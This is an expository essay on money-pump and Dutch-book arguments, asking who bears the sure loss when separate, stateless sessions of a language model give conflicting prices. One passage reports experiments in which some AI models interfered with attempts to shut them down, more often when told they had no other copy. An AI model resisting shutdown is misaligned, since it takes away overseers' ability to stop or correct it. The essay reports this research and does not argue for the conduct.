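# Money-Pump Arguments and Separate AI Sessions: Who Bears the Loss

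## What a money pump is and what an AI session is

Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments come from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to someone with inconsistent preferences, that leaves them paying for what they could have kept for free. A Dutch book is the counterpart for inconsistent beliefs, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the bettor's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use both to argue that inconsistency is a defect, since someone could exploit it for a guaranteed profit.

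The victim in a money-pump story is normally one person, who makes the trades, pays for them, remembers them and minds the loss. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fits this description badly because it can hold many conversations at once, and nothing carries over from one to another unless someone adds a way to link them. The model may quote one price to a customer and a conflicting price to the next. A trader could then profit from the difference, but it is much less clear who has lost the money than it would be if the victim were a person.

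### The money pump

Suppose someone owns a good A and has 10 in cash. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so their preferences run in a circle. They will pay 1 to exchange any good for one they like better. A trader with B and C in stock makes three offers.

| Trade | Owner gives up | Owner receives | Owner pays | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | C | B | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 | 7 |

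Each trade gives the owner something they prefer to what they had. At the end they hold A again and are 3 poorer. Nothing in their preferences stops the trader from repeating the cycle until the owner runs out of money.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the example that started the literature, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A job candidate understandably cares more about prestige than about a small difference in pay, but more about a large difference in pay than about prestige. He has an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He would rather be an assistant professor at 6,000, would prefer an associate professorship at 5,500 to that, and would prefer the original full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him 20 dollars for each change of contract, so after three changes he has his original contract and has paid the dean 60 dollars.

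A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. If a third of a committee ranks three goods A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds of the members prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Anyone who acts on the majority's preferences therefore has circular preferences.

The pump also requires some willingness to pay, so a person could escape it by accepting only free swaps. Gustafsson replies that anyone who really prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would pay something, perhaps a tiny amount, to get it.

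Gustafsson's definition of a money-pump argument is stricter than the dean's story. The argument must show that people who break some supposed rule of rationality, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for a thing they could have had for nothing, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face. The definition requires this knowledge because losing to somebody better informed need not be irrational. A buyer who overpays for a car with a hidden fault, for example, has made no mistake in reasoning. The requirement is a problem for the simple pump in the table, since a person with foresight can break it off, but Gustafsson constructs other pumps that work against people who look ahead.

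If a money-pump argument succeeds, it shows that the rule is a requirement of rationality, whether or not a greedy dean is actually present. Gustafsson is concerned with the structure of the preferences, and he uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the view that people should rank options by how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. He says he finds compelling pumps for three of the four axioms and an argument that falls just short for the fourth, continuity. He also denies that money is special, since someone who does not prefer having more money makes no mistake by giving it away. The loss has to be a loss by the loser's own standards, which is easy to overlook when the loser is human, because people usually want money.

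### The Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* follows the usual practice of tying credences to prices. If someone has a credence of 0.3 that a horse will win, a ticket that pays 10 if it wins is worth 3 to them, and they will buy or sell the ticket at that price.

Suppose Ash and Birch are two of several runners in a race. A bettor has credence 0.3 that Ash will win, 0.3 that Birch will win, and 0.8 that one of them will win. Since they cannot both win, the last figure should be 0.6. A bookmaker who notices this buys a ticket on Ash and a ticket on Birch from the bettor for 3 each, and sells the bettor a ticket on "Ash or Birch" for 8. Each ticket pays its holder 10 if it wins. The bettor's results are as follows.

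| Winner | Ticket sold on Ash | Ticket sold on Birch | Ticket bought on "Ash or Birch" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 − 10 = −7 | +3 | 10 − 8 = +2 | −2 |
| Birch | +3 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 10 − 8 = +2 | −2 |
| Another horse | +3 | +3 | −8 | −2 |

The bettor has spent 8 and taken in 6 before the race begins, for a loss of 2. The result of the race doesn't change this loss, because the bettor collects on the joint ticket whatever they owe on a single ticket.

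In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can reason properly with probabilities, the researchers write the general case as one sum:

$$\text{total} = s_1(x_1 - p_1) + s_2(x_2 - p_2) + \dots + s_n(x_n - p_n)$$

Each bracket belongs to one bet. The letter p is the bettor's credence in the event being bet on, and x is 1 if that event happens and 0 if it does not. The stake s is positive for a ticket the bettor buys and negative for one the bettor sells. A Dutch book exists when somebody can choose stakes that make the total negative whatever the outcome. In the race the stakes are −10, −10 and +10, so if Ash wins the sum is −10(1 − 0.3) − 10(0 − 0.3) + 10(1 − 0.8) = −2. Multiplying every stake by 100 raises the loss to 200, so the size of a loss doesn't measure how inconsistent the bettor's credences are.

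The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". A theorem shows that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no such set exists for credences that obey the laws. Hájek stresses the importance of the converse. If everyone were open to a sure loss whatever they believed, the threat of one would be no reason to believe anything in particular.

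Taken literally, the threat is weak anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, which shares its title with Hájek's article, points out that the loss is sure only if the parties actually place and settle the bets. The bettor can always decline. Many philosophers therefore treat the bookmaker as a device for exposing a fault already present in the bettor's valuations. For the bettor above, the prospect of receiving 10 if Ash or Birch wins is worth 6 when it comes as two tickets and 8 when it comes as one. Ramsey thought it absurd that a person's choices should depend on the wording of an offer in this way, and the philosopher Brad Armendt called the condition "divided-mind inconsistency".

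### A continuing holding and a shared account

The money pump and the Dutch book depend on different arrangements, and the difference decides a good deal once separate conversations are involved.

The pump in the first table requires the owner to keep what they get from each trade, since they can swap C for B only if they still have C. If three strangers with the same circular preferences each own one A, the trader can sell C to one of them for 1, but he cannot then offer B to another in exchange for C, because that stranger has no C. With one trade each, the best he can do is sell C to all three and collect 3. That is the same sum as before, but each stranger now holds something they prefer to what they had, at a price they were glad to pay, and none has completed the circle. Several people could complete it together if they shared a holding. Three clerks who draw on one firm's warehouse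 could each give up what a colleague had brought in, and the firm would end with its original stock and less cash.

In a Dutch book, no step depends on another in this way. The ticket on Ash uses up nothing that the ticket on Birch requires, and the bets can be made in any order, at once or over several days. One clerk could sell the ticket on Ash, another could sell the ticket on Birch, and a third could buy the joint ticket, without any of them speaking to the others. If one firm's account covers all three tickets, the firm is certain to lose 2. The book requires only a shared account, meaning a single stock of money that covers the results of several decisions.

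Adding up the results of several bets relies on what Hájek calls the package principle, which says that the value someone puts on a collection of bets is the sum of the values they put on each. Critics of the principle have good counterexamples. In the encyclopedia entry, a man with 4 dollars needs 2 for the bus. He might happily stake 2 on either of two wagers but refuse to take both, since he could end up walking home. So the sum matters only to someone for whom the results belong together, and when separate parties make the bets, we have to ask whether there is anyone like that.

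### What happens in a session

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which continuations are likely given the text so far. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A session is one conversation, and an instance is the model as it runs in one session. All sessions with a model use the same weights, so a thousand simultaneous sessions are a thousand instances of one set of weights. The weights change only through further training, not through use.

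A stateless model carries nothing over from one session to the next, and in the most common arrangement it carries nothing over between turns of a conversation either. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who connect their own products to the Claude models, the service is stateless by default and the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. When a customer types a third message, for example, the software sends all three of the customer's messages and the two earlier replies. The model seems to remember the conversation because it processes the whole text again for each reply.

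According to the same guide, the earlier replies in the text need not come from Claude, because the programmer can write them. For the next reply, a commitment the model made ten minutes ago therefore exists only as a line in a file that somebody else keeps. That person can delete the line, which leaves the instance with no trace of the commitment, or add a promise the model never made, which then becomes part of the instance's history. Anthropic also offers a test feature that stores the conversation on its own computers, but it is meant for continuing one session, and the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

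Memory features can link sessions by saving notes from one conversation and placing them in the text of another. The question here concerns sessions that are not linked.

Two unlinked sessions can easily give conflicting answers even though the weights are identical, because customers word their questions differently and chat software usually picks among the likely continuations partly at random. Ramsey's complaint about people whose choices depend on the wording of an offer applies directly to the model, and one test in *From Prompts to Posteriors* is whether a model's probabilities attach to events or only to descriptions of them. A conflict between sessions may not amount to inconsistency, however. Hájek considers a single person who values the same thing in two ways, and suggests that this may at first look like inconstancy, as when a restaurant's chef is good one night and poor the next.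 He thinks a case can be made for calling it inconsistency, but only if the two valuations really are of the same thing. With two sessions, it is also unclear whether the same party made both valuations.

### Four possible losers

The bearer of a loss is whoever is worse off, by their own standards, after all the trades. When a model is involved, four parties could bear the loss, and two of them are on the AI side.

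The weights are numbers in a file, and a bad trade leaves them unchanged. They are still the obvious candidate for anyone who pictures "the model" as one trader contradicting itself, because they are the only thing all the sessions share. The instance is more directly involved in the trade. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a person converses with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware that runs it. He calls such entities "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his view, two sessions that quote conflicting prices contain two quasi-agents that share the same weights.

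*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, includes an account that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and the larger system that surrounds the model. The weights and the instance matter most for a loss on a particular trade, because the trade happens in one session and the clash appears when we compare sessions that run on the same weights.

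The other two candidates, the operator and the user, are people or companies. The operator deploys a model and offers it to others, as a shop does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The user talks to the model and may act on its answers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates the legal problem of linking an AI's action to a responsible human from the harder one of telling AI agents apart. In its example, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and the question is whether the law should count one agent or eighteen. The paper proposes counting by goals, so that copies pursuing one coherent set of goals are one agent and copies with rival goals are several.

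### Four questions for every case

The job candidate in the dean's office decides on each swap, pays with his own money, remembers what he agreed to, and regrets the 60 dollars. With a language model, four different parties can fill these roles, so it helps to ask in each case who decides, who holds the money, who records the commitments, and who cares about the total.

Who decides is open to dispute even in simple cases. The operator writes standing instructions, the user makes a request, and the instance produces an answer that neither has seen before. Arbel and colleagues hold that when an AI agent plans an event and chooses the venue, the simplest description is that the AI made the decision. That is plausible for a model that can book the room itself, but a model that only quotes a price has not traded until a person, or a program a person set up, acts on the quote.

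Money is easier to trace because it sits in an account, which at present belongs to a person or a firm. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts in its own name, and any instance with its digital certificate could spend from the same funds. An A-corp would provide the shared account that a Dutch book requires. If it kept goods in stock, it would also provide the continuing holding that a money pump requires.

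By default, whoever runs the software that stores the conversation, usually the operator, keeps the record of commitments. The user may have a copy. The instance has the text for as long as the software keeps sending it.

Whether a party cares about the total is the hardest question to settle, because it depends on what the party wants. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so that Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. If each is content so long as one of them gets what she wants, the two behave as a single agent, and a penalty has to fall on both to have any effect. Two instances of one model might be related in either way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Some models in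 these experiments interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. But the experiments were about survival, and the effect followed a change in the prompt's wording. An instance that behaves differently when it has no copies may still be indifferent to a loss of 2 in a session it cannot read.

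## Two bettors who disagree: a sure loss that neither suffers

Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain today, and Bob has a credence of 0.4. Each is consistent, since Ann's credence in a dry day is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.6. A bookie sells Ann a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. He charges her 60, which is what the ticket is worth to her. He then buys an identical ticket from Bob for 40, which is what it is worth to Bob. Bob must pay the bookie 100 if it rains.

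| Weather | Ann | Bob | Ann and Bob together | Bookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 − 60 = +40 | 40 − 100 = −60 | −20 | +20 |
| Dry | −60 | +40 | −20 | +20 |

Ann and Bob together lose 20 whatever the weather, but neither of them faces a sure loss. If it rains, Ann gains 40 and Bob loses 60, and if it stays dry, Ann loses 60 and Bob gains 40. The bookie's profit of 20 is their combined loss, and neither of them ever loses exactly that amount.

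The idea comes from Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, which Easwaran and Stern quote at length in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen is out shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25 per cent and hers is 50. A bookie stakes 1 dollar against the husband's 3 that it will rain, and 2 dollars against the wife's 2 that it will not. If it rains, the bookie collects 3 dollars from the husband and pays the wife 2. If it stays dry, he pays the husband 1 and collects 2 from the wife, so he gains a dollar either way.

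The trick works with any two people who disagree. Bradley (2024) explains in *How to lose your memory without losing your money* that people with different credences will gladly bet against each other, because each expects to profit, so both will pay a middleman a little to arrange the bet. Ann and Bob could have traded the ticket directly at 50, and each would have expected to gain 10. The bookie sets his two prices so that he keeps both expected gains. In a larger group, he would sell to the member with the highest credence and buy from the member with the lowest.

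Ann and Bob each decide for themselves and pay with their own money. Only the bookie has a record of both bets, and only he has any interest in the total.

### One person at two times

Christensen used the couple to make a point about single people who change their minds. Philosophers had argued that a rational person must revise their credences by certain rules, because a bookie can guarantee himself a profit by betting with a rule-breaker before and after the revision, a series of bets called a Dutch strategy. The most important rule, conditionalization, requires someone who learns a fact, and nothing else, to adopt the credences they already had on the supposition of that fact. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch strategy to defend a second rule, Reflection, which requires people to trust their future selves. Their credence in a claim today, on the supposition that their credence in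 it tomorrow will be 0.9, must be 0.9.

Christensen thought Reflection absurd, and *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) retells his most awkward counterexample. A woman suspects that a drug in her drink will make her 95 per cent confident that none of her credences is above 90 per cent. If she does become this confident, she will be wrong, because her confidence is itself a credence of 95 per cent. The laws of probability therefore require her present credence in the claim, conditional on her becoming this confident, to be zero, while Reflection requires it to be 95 per cent.

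If a Dutch strategy can support a rule like that, something must be wrong with the method, and the couple's case shows what. A bookie can take any Dutch strategy against one person and offer the later bets to somebody else who has the credences that the first person was going to have. The bets, prices and profit are the same whether one person changes her mind or two people disagree.

People can also face a sure loss after changing their minds for good reasons. In Bradley's example, someone has no idea on Sunday whether Monday will be cloudy, so they have a credence of 0.5 and pay 5 for a ticket that returns 10 if it is not cloudy. On Monday they see clouds, their credence rises to 0.9, and they pay 9 for a ticket that returns 11 if it is cloudy. They will lose 3 if the day counts as cloudy and 4 if it doesn't, even though they responded reasonably to what they saw.

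Christensen concludes that a sure loss against a set of credences reveals a fault only if there is some independent reason for those credences to agree. There is such a reason for one person's credences at one moment, but not for Ann's and Bob's. An independent reason is still needed for one person's credences on Sunday and Monday, and the bookie's profit does not provide it. Miller observes that this conclusion is a problem for Christensen, who accepts conditionalization but has to give up its leading support.

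### A joint account

A Dutch strategy against one person may look more alarming than a disagreement between two people about the weather, perhaps because a single person usually has one bank account. Suppose, then, that Ann and Bob pool their money. Now only the last two columns of the table matter to them, and they are certain to be 20 poorer. Under the definition of a bearer used here, both of them bear the loss, provided both would rather have the money.

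In the shopping story, Christensen counts the money as his and hers. Easwaran and Stern nevertheless take him to hold that the couple may reasonably differ about rain "despite the shared bank account". Darrell Rowbottom, whom they quote, replied in 2013 that this can't be right for a couple who can talk to each other, because it would be irrational for them to keep making bets that drain their joint funds whatever happens when a conversation would prevent it. He says he consults his wife before investing a significant sum of their money.

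Ann and Bob share the loss through their joint account, but this gives neither of them a reason to bet differently. Ann thinks her own purchase is fair and the household loses because Bob sold a ticket worth 60 for only 40. Bob thinks the ticket is worth 40, so he considers his sale fair and attributes the loss to Ann's paying 60. If Ann hears about Bob's bet and cancels hers, she still expects the household to lose 20. To avoid the loss, they have to act together, either by agreeing on one price or by letting only one of them bet.

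This fits Easwaran and Stern's view that there is pressure towards coherence whenever the parties share an interest in the result and can coordinate, whether they are different people or "time slices", meaning one person at different times. Easwaran and Stern return to the couple in the shop, who are now buying dinner for that evening. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast, they have wasted money and can eat only one of the meals, so they should have talked first. Earlier, in the car park, nothing they were doing together depended on the weather, so they were free to disagree. A bookie could have exploited their disagreement there, but couples do not usually have to plan for that.

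A political example separates the two conditions. Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul has a credence of 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and takes a step that gains the party 1 point in the polls if it rises and loses 2 if it falls. Mitch has a credence of 1/3, and takes a step that loses the party 2 points if the market rises and gains 1 if it falls. Together they lose the party a point either way. Easwaran and Stern fault them for this, since they want the same thing and could have consulted each other. If the second gambler is instead Nancy, from the opposing party, nobody is at fault, because she has no wish to protect Paul's party and may enjoy the result. If the second gambler is Sheldon, a billionaire who supports the party but is legally barred from coordinating with Paul, the outcome is unfortunate for both men but doesn't show that either is irrational.

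The same conditions apply to one person over time. Most people care about their own future and can remember their plans, so the demand for coherence across their lives is usually strong. It weakens with a serious memory disorder, or after a conversion so complete that someone sees their earlier self as a competitor. Easwaran and Stern think that both conditions come in degrees, but they have no formula for measuring them. They also leave open what "able to coordinate" means for a man who got drunk and cannot remember last night, since his earlier self could have drunk less even though his present self could not have done better.

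One could reply that Paul and Mitch need a joint plan of action but can keep their separate opinions about the stock market. Easwaran and Stern answer that people who plan together don't know which options each will face later, so they have to agree in advance on how large a possible gain justifies how large a possible loss, and that ratio is a credence. Easwaran and Stern allow that one could call these "institutional credences" and distinguish them from private ones, though they doubt that the two are very different. The distinction seems important for a Dutch book, because Ann and Bob can protect their account by agreeing to trade at 50 while still disagreeing about rain. The joint account gives them a reason to quote the same price, but that alone isn't a reason to agree about rain.

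### Who gives way

Bradley's answer to Christensen depends on what the bettors know. He asks why no industry exists to profit from forgetful people, since forgetting changes their credences and any change seems to open them to a Dutch strategy. His explanation is that the losses that matter come from an *explicit* Dutch strategy, in which the bettor knows, when making each bet, the stakes and odds of all the bets and that they belong to one scheme.

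People who learn are safe from this. If the person in the cloud example knew on Sunday what odds they would accept on Monday, they would realise they were about to learn something, raise their credence at once, and refuse the first bet. Forgetful people are also safe. If they know that a bet completes a scheme against them, they can work out which way they bet before, and should then move back towards the opinion they held when they were better informed. In both cases the less informed self defers to the better informed one. Bradley concludes that an explicit strategy can succeed only if neither self defers, as might happen after a religious conversion, when the earlier and later selves each think the other has misread the same evidence.

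The same reasoning applies to Ann and Bob if the bookie tells them everything. If Bob thinks Ann has seen a better forecast, he will raise his credence and no longer sell at 40. If each thinks the other is the worse judge, both will knowingly take their bets, and because their accounts are separate, neither has anything to regret in advance. Bradley would call a single person whose earlier and later credences disagreed in this way incoherent over time, but not necessarily irrational. Someone who expects to change their mind irrationally tomorrow, but is in fact about to learn something, will sensibly refuse to trust their later self. Bradley therefore ends up close to Christensen on whether mismatched credences prove a failure of reason.

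Miller opposes excusing the couple and the changing mind while condemning the ordinary Dutch book. William Talbott had proposed in 1991 that only losses the bettor is aware of should count, and Miller objects that rationality requires more than avoiding losses one can foresee. His own account uses the computer science concept of a Byzantine fault, which makes a component give different answers to different parts of a system. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If nobody catches the fault and the parts cannot reach the agreement they need, the result is a Byzantine failure. Without a way to detect forged messages, the loyal generals can outvote one traitor only if there are at least four generals in all, so two people who disagree cannot settle the matter by a vote. Miller argues that Dutch books, Dutch strategies and disagreements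 between equals all arise from such failures, and that there is no principled reason to fault an ideally rational agent only for the first. He adds that this ideal is not a standard for human beings.

The comparison explains well why Ann and Bob may be stuck. Neither accepts the other as a checker, and there is no third person they both trust. But a Byzantine failure counts as a failure only in a system whose parts have to agree, such as a pair of altimeters in one aircraft. Two people with separate money don't have to agree, and Christensen's point was that the bookie gives them no reason to.

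### A diagnosis without a victim

So far the loss has mattered because somebody might suffer it, but many defenders of Dutch book arguments say that this is a misunderstanding. A person's credences can be inconsistent even if they never meet a bookie or refuse to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the force of the argument cannot lie in the danger of losing money. On this view, the sure loss is a symptom of an inconsistency that was there before anyone offered a bet.

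The diagnostic reading goes back to Ramsey. However, *Dutch Book Arguments* says that he mentioned the Dutch book only in passing and that philosophers still dispute what he meant to show by it. Ramsey wrote that credences that break the laws of probability also break the laws of preference. Brian Skyrms later described the laws of probability as conditions for valuing bets consistently "no matter how described". On this view, the bettor on Ash and Birch would be just as mistaken if someone else paid all his debts.

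Christensen agrees with Ramsey and Skyrms that vulnerability to a sure loss is a symptom of inconsistency, but he thinks they misidentify the inconsistency. They locate it in the person's preferences between bets, which requires that having a credence partly consists in having certain preferences. He asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, something is wrong with its beliefs, even though it has no preferences. He therefore proposes a weaker link between credences and bets. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions* a bet at two to one, which means that, other things being equal, a person with that credence ought to regard the bet as fair, whether or not they want to make it.

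The argument then has three steps. First, credences sanction certain odds as fair. Second, if anyone can work out how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss without knowing how the world will turn out, something is wrong with those odds. Third, if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs.

This is a strong reason to think that a Dutch book needs no bearer. The diagnosis applies even to a being without preferences, which has no standards by which it could be worse off. But it doesn't apply to Ann and Bob, because of the word "single" in the third step. Ann's credences sanction buying at 60 and Bob's sanction selling at 40, but neither person's credences sanction both. If the bookie offered Ann both bets, she would accept the first and decline the second. So the argument needs one holder of the attitudes, even if it doesn't need anyone who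 loses money.

This makes the diagnostic reading less helpful when we don't know how many minds are present. If Chalmers is right that each conversation with a language model involves its own quasi-agent, two sessions that price the same ticket at 60 and 40 are in the position of Ann and Bob. If the beliefs belong to the weights instead, the two prices show that a single mind is inconsistent. We have to decide between these views before we can diagnose an inconsistency.

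For one person at two times, *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* offers a way to place all the bets with a single holder. In its example, Christensen is going out to dinner with his department. He has a credence of 0.5 that they will go to a restaurant named Thong Thai, and a credence of 0.9 that he will enjoy the meal if they do. But he follows an odd rule for changing his mind, which will lower the second credence to 0.8 when he learns that they are going there. The usual Dutch strategy exploits the difference after he changes his mind, but Christensen points out that the bookie needn't wait. If he already endorses 0.8 as the reasonable credence to have on learning the news, he should already regard a bet at those odds as fair if it is conditional on their going to Thong Thai. The bookie can therefore place all three bets before anyone knows where dinner will be.

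| What happens | Bet at 0.9 on enjoying Thong Thai | Bet on going there | Bet at 0.8 against enjoying Thong Thai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thong Thai, enjoys it | +10 | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Thong Thai, doesn't enjoy it | −90 | +5 | +80 | −5 |
| Another restaurant | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The conflict is now between two things that one person accepts at one time, and it depends on his endorsing the rule. Christensen also describes someone who would become sure that a friend will quit smoking as soon as he heard that the friend was trying, simply because the news would move him. That person is disposed to change his mind, but he does not now think the future opinion reasonable, and nothing he now accepts sanctions a bet on it. Christensen is cautious even about the diner, since a rule isn't a belief and it is a stretch to call the two inconsistent.

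Some philosophers leave money out in another way, by measuring how far credences fall from the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the correct value, 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Easwaran and Stern show that two people with different credences in the same claim always do worse in total than they would with some shared credence in between. Ann and Bob's total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If both moved to 0.5, it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. So the pair also has a sure loss of accuracy, and again it may not matter to either of them. If it rains, Ann's score is 0.16, and a compromise would have worsened it to 0.25. Easwaran and Stern think the total matters to partners in a joint inquiry, but not to rival fossil hunters who care only about being right themselves.

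### A loss under every interpretation

Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* treats a Dutch book as a test of something close to logical inconsistency. A set of claims is logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true, whatever their non-logical words mean. "All pencils are fish" is consistent, since it would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. But "all pencils are fish" and "there is a pencil that is not a fish" cannot both be true on any reading. Similarly, Mahtani counts a person's credences as incoherent if there is a set of bets that the person would regard as fair but would lose on under every interpretation of the claims.

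Her first example is Alan, who has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He pays 1.10 for two tickets, one on each claim, and exactly one of them will return 1, so he loses 0.10 whatever "whale" means. In another example, Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but her credence that she has this credence is only 0.8. A bookie who could see her credences would pay her 0.80 for a ticket that obliges her to pay 1 if her credence about London is 0.75, and would be sure to gain 0.20. Few people would call Charlotte incoherent for being unsure of her own credence, and she isn't incoherent on Mahtani's test, because if "credence" meant half of what it does mean, the claim on the ticket would be false and she would keep the 0.80.

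The test also gives Mahtani a different solution to Christensen's problem. The Dutch strategy for Reflection relies on bets about the person's own future credence, and, as with Charlotte, the person comes out ahead on some readings of "credence". Reflection therefore loses its support for a reason unrelated to time, so we need not abandon every argument with bets at different times. Mahtani leaves open whether the Dutch strategy for conditionalization succeeds, partly because that rule seems to count forgetting as irrational.

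She pictures the bookie with a spreadsheet that lists one person's claims and credences but not what the claims mean. He can refresh it at any time to see the current figures, but he can't see future ones. Otherwise he could take money from anybody whose opinions change, such as a cricket fan whose credence that a match will be cancelled goes from 0.5 to 0.75 as storm clouds gather. This restriction would not protect Ann and Bob, because both their credences are available now. If the bookie enters her 0.6 and his 0.4 for "it will rain" on the same sheet, the bets lose 20 under every interpretation of the sentence, so the pair would fail the test that Charlotte passes.

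Ann and Bob are protected because Mahtani's spreadsheet belongs to one agent. The test itself partly justifies this restriction, since a sentence has one meaning throughout a person's sheet, whichever meaning that is, but logic doesn't guarantee that two people mean the same thing by the same words. If Ann's sentence were true and Bob's false, each would win 40.

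## One trader who takes each offer separately

Ann and Bob's combined loss could hurt them only if they shared an account. A person who trades alone has one account, so whatever she loses on Monday is missing on Tuesday. But a bookie can be sure of taking her money only if her opinions are inconsistent and she considers his offers one at a time.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that nobody can use a money pump or Dutch book to exploit a trader who practises unified decision-making, which means choosing a whole package of trades at once instead of judging each trade separately. He assumes that she breaks some supposed rule of rationality, but is good at logic and arithmetic and would rather be better off than worse off. If a package is certain to lose money, she can do the sum and see that refusing everything is better.

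Rabinowicz makes his claim only about competent reasoners, so a Dutch book that consists of a single bet is not an exception to it. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will either rain or not rain will accept 90 for a ticket that is certain to cost her 100. She loses 10 on a single decision because she has failed to recognise a logical truth.

### A Dutch book over two days

Rabinowicz illustrates the claim with a Dutch strategy against someone who breaks Reflection, the rule that people should trust their future credences. The numbers in this example come from Christensen. Dora is waiting for a ship. On Monday she thinks there is one chance in five that she will wake up gloomy on Tuesday, in which case her credence that the ship will be on time will be 0.5 or less. She regards such gloom as baseless. Her Monday credence that the ship will be on time, given that she will be gloomy on Tuesday,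 is 0.75.

On Monday a bookie sells her two tickets. The gloom ticket costs 1 and pays 5 if she is gloomy on Tuesday. The ship ticket costs 15 and pays 20 if the ship is on time, but the bookie refunds the price if she isn't gloomy. Both prices are fair by her Monday credences. If she is gloomy on Tuesday, the bookie buys a ticket from her for 10 that pays him 20 if the ship is on time. By then she considers 10 a fair price or better.

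| What happens | Gloom ticket bought for 1 | Ship ticket bought for 15 | Ship ticket sold for 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, ship on time | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Gloomy, ship late | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| Not gloomy | −1 | 0 | no offer | −1 |

The table assumes that the bookie reads Dora's mood correctly. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that the argument for Reflection depends entirely on this assumption. If the bookie mistakes a gloomy Dora for a cheerful one, he makes no offer on Tuesday. She is then 9 better off if the ship is on time, provided they settle Monday's tickets by her actual mood. Rescorla concludes that breaking Reflection does not expose anyone to a sure loss, since bookies make mistakes about other people's credences and people make mistakes about their own. This is a serious objection, but it matters less when a trader announces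 her prices, as a shop or a chatbot does.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1993 that a persistent bookie can exploit Dora even if she knows his plan and could refuse Monday's tickets to spoil it. He makes Tuesday's offer whether or not she bought anything on Monday, and adds a small reward to each bet, say 0.10. Dora cannot prevent her gloomy self from selling the ship ticket for 10.10, although on Monday she thinks it will then be worth 15. Since there is one chance in five that she will be gloomy, she expects to lose 0.98 if she refuses Monday's tickets and 0.78 if she buys them. So she buys them, and is certain to lose either 0.70, if she is gloomy, or 0.80, if she isn't.

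Dora knows everything the bookie knows and makes the better choice each time, but she still loses. She would lose nothing if she could decide on Monday about all three tickets together. According to Rabinowicz, her Monday purchases are reasonable if her choices that day affect neither what the bookie offers on Tuesday nor how she responds. Separate sessions with a stateless model usually meet both conditions. An instance that turns down an offer cannot stop the customer from opening another session, where the next instance won't know about the refusal.

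Rabinowicz concludes that arguments of this kind give people a reason to obey the rules only if they are going to decide piecemeal, because obedience then protects them from exploitation. Someone who can decide everything together doesn't need the protection, but few people can do so for long, since whole packages are hard to compare and a plan made today may not control what they do next month. Obeying the rules can also mean giving up too much. Dora would have to abandon a sensible distrust of her moods to obey Reflection, and Rabinowicz thinks it unreasonable to make that sort of sacrifice to avoid every possible loss. He supports his thesis by working through the standard examples and does not claim to have proved it for all cases.

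### Why foresight does not stop the pump

The simple money pump also fails against an owner who looks ahead. In the first table, the trader uses the owner's cyclic preferences to move her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Suppose that only the last swap costs anything. She can work backwards from it, a method known as backward induction. If she holds B, she will pay 1 to have A again, so accepting B means ending with A and 1 less. She prefers C to that, so she swaps A for C and then stops, having paid nothing.

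Rabinowicz had already found a pump that defeats this reasoning. The trader comes three times, and if the owner refuses an offer, he repeats it on his next visit. On the last visit she will accept whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she has. On the second visit, she will therefore end up one step further round the circle if she accepts than if she refuses, and she prefers every step to the one before it. The same is true on the first visit. So she accepts all three offers and pays to get back her original A.

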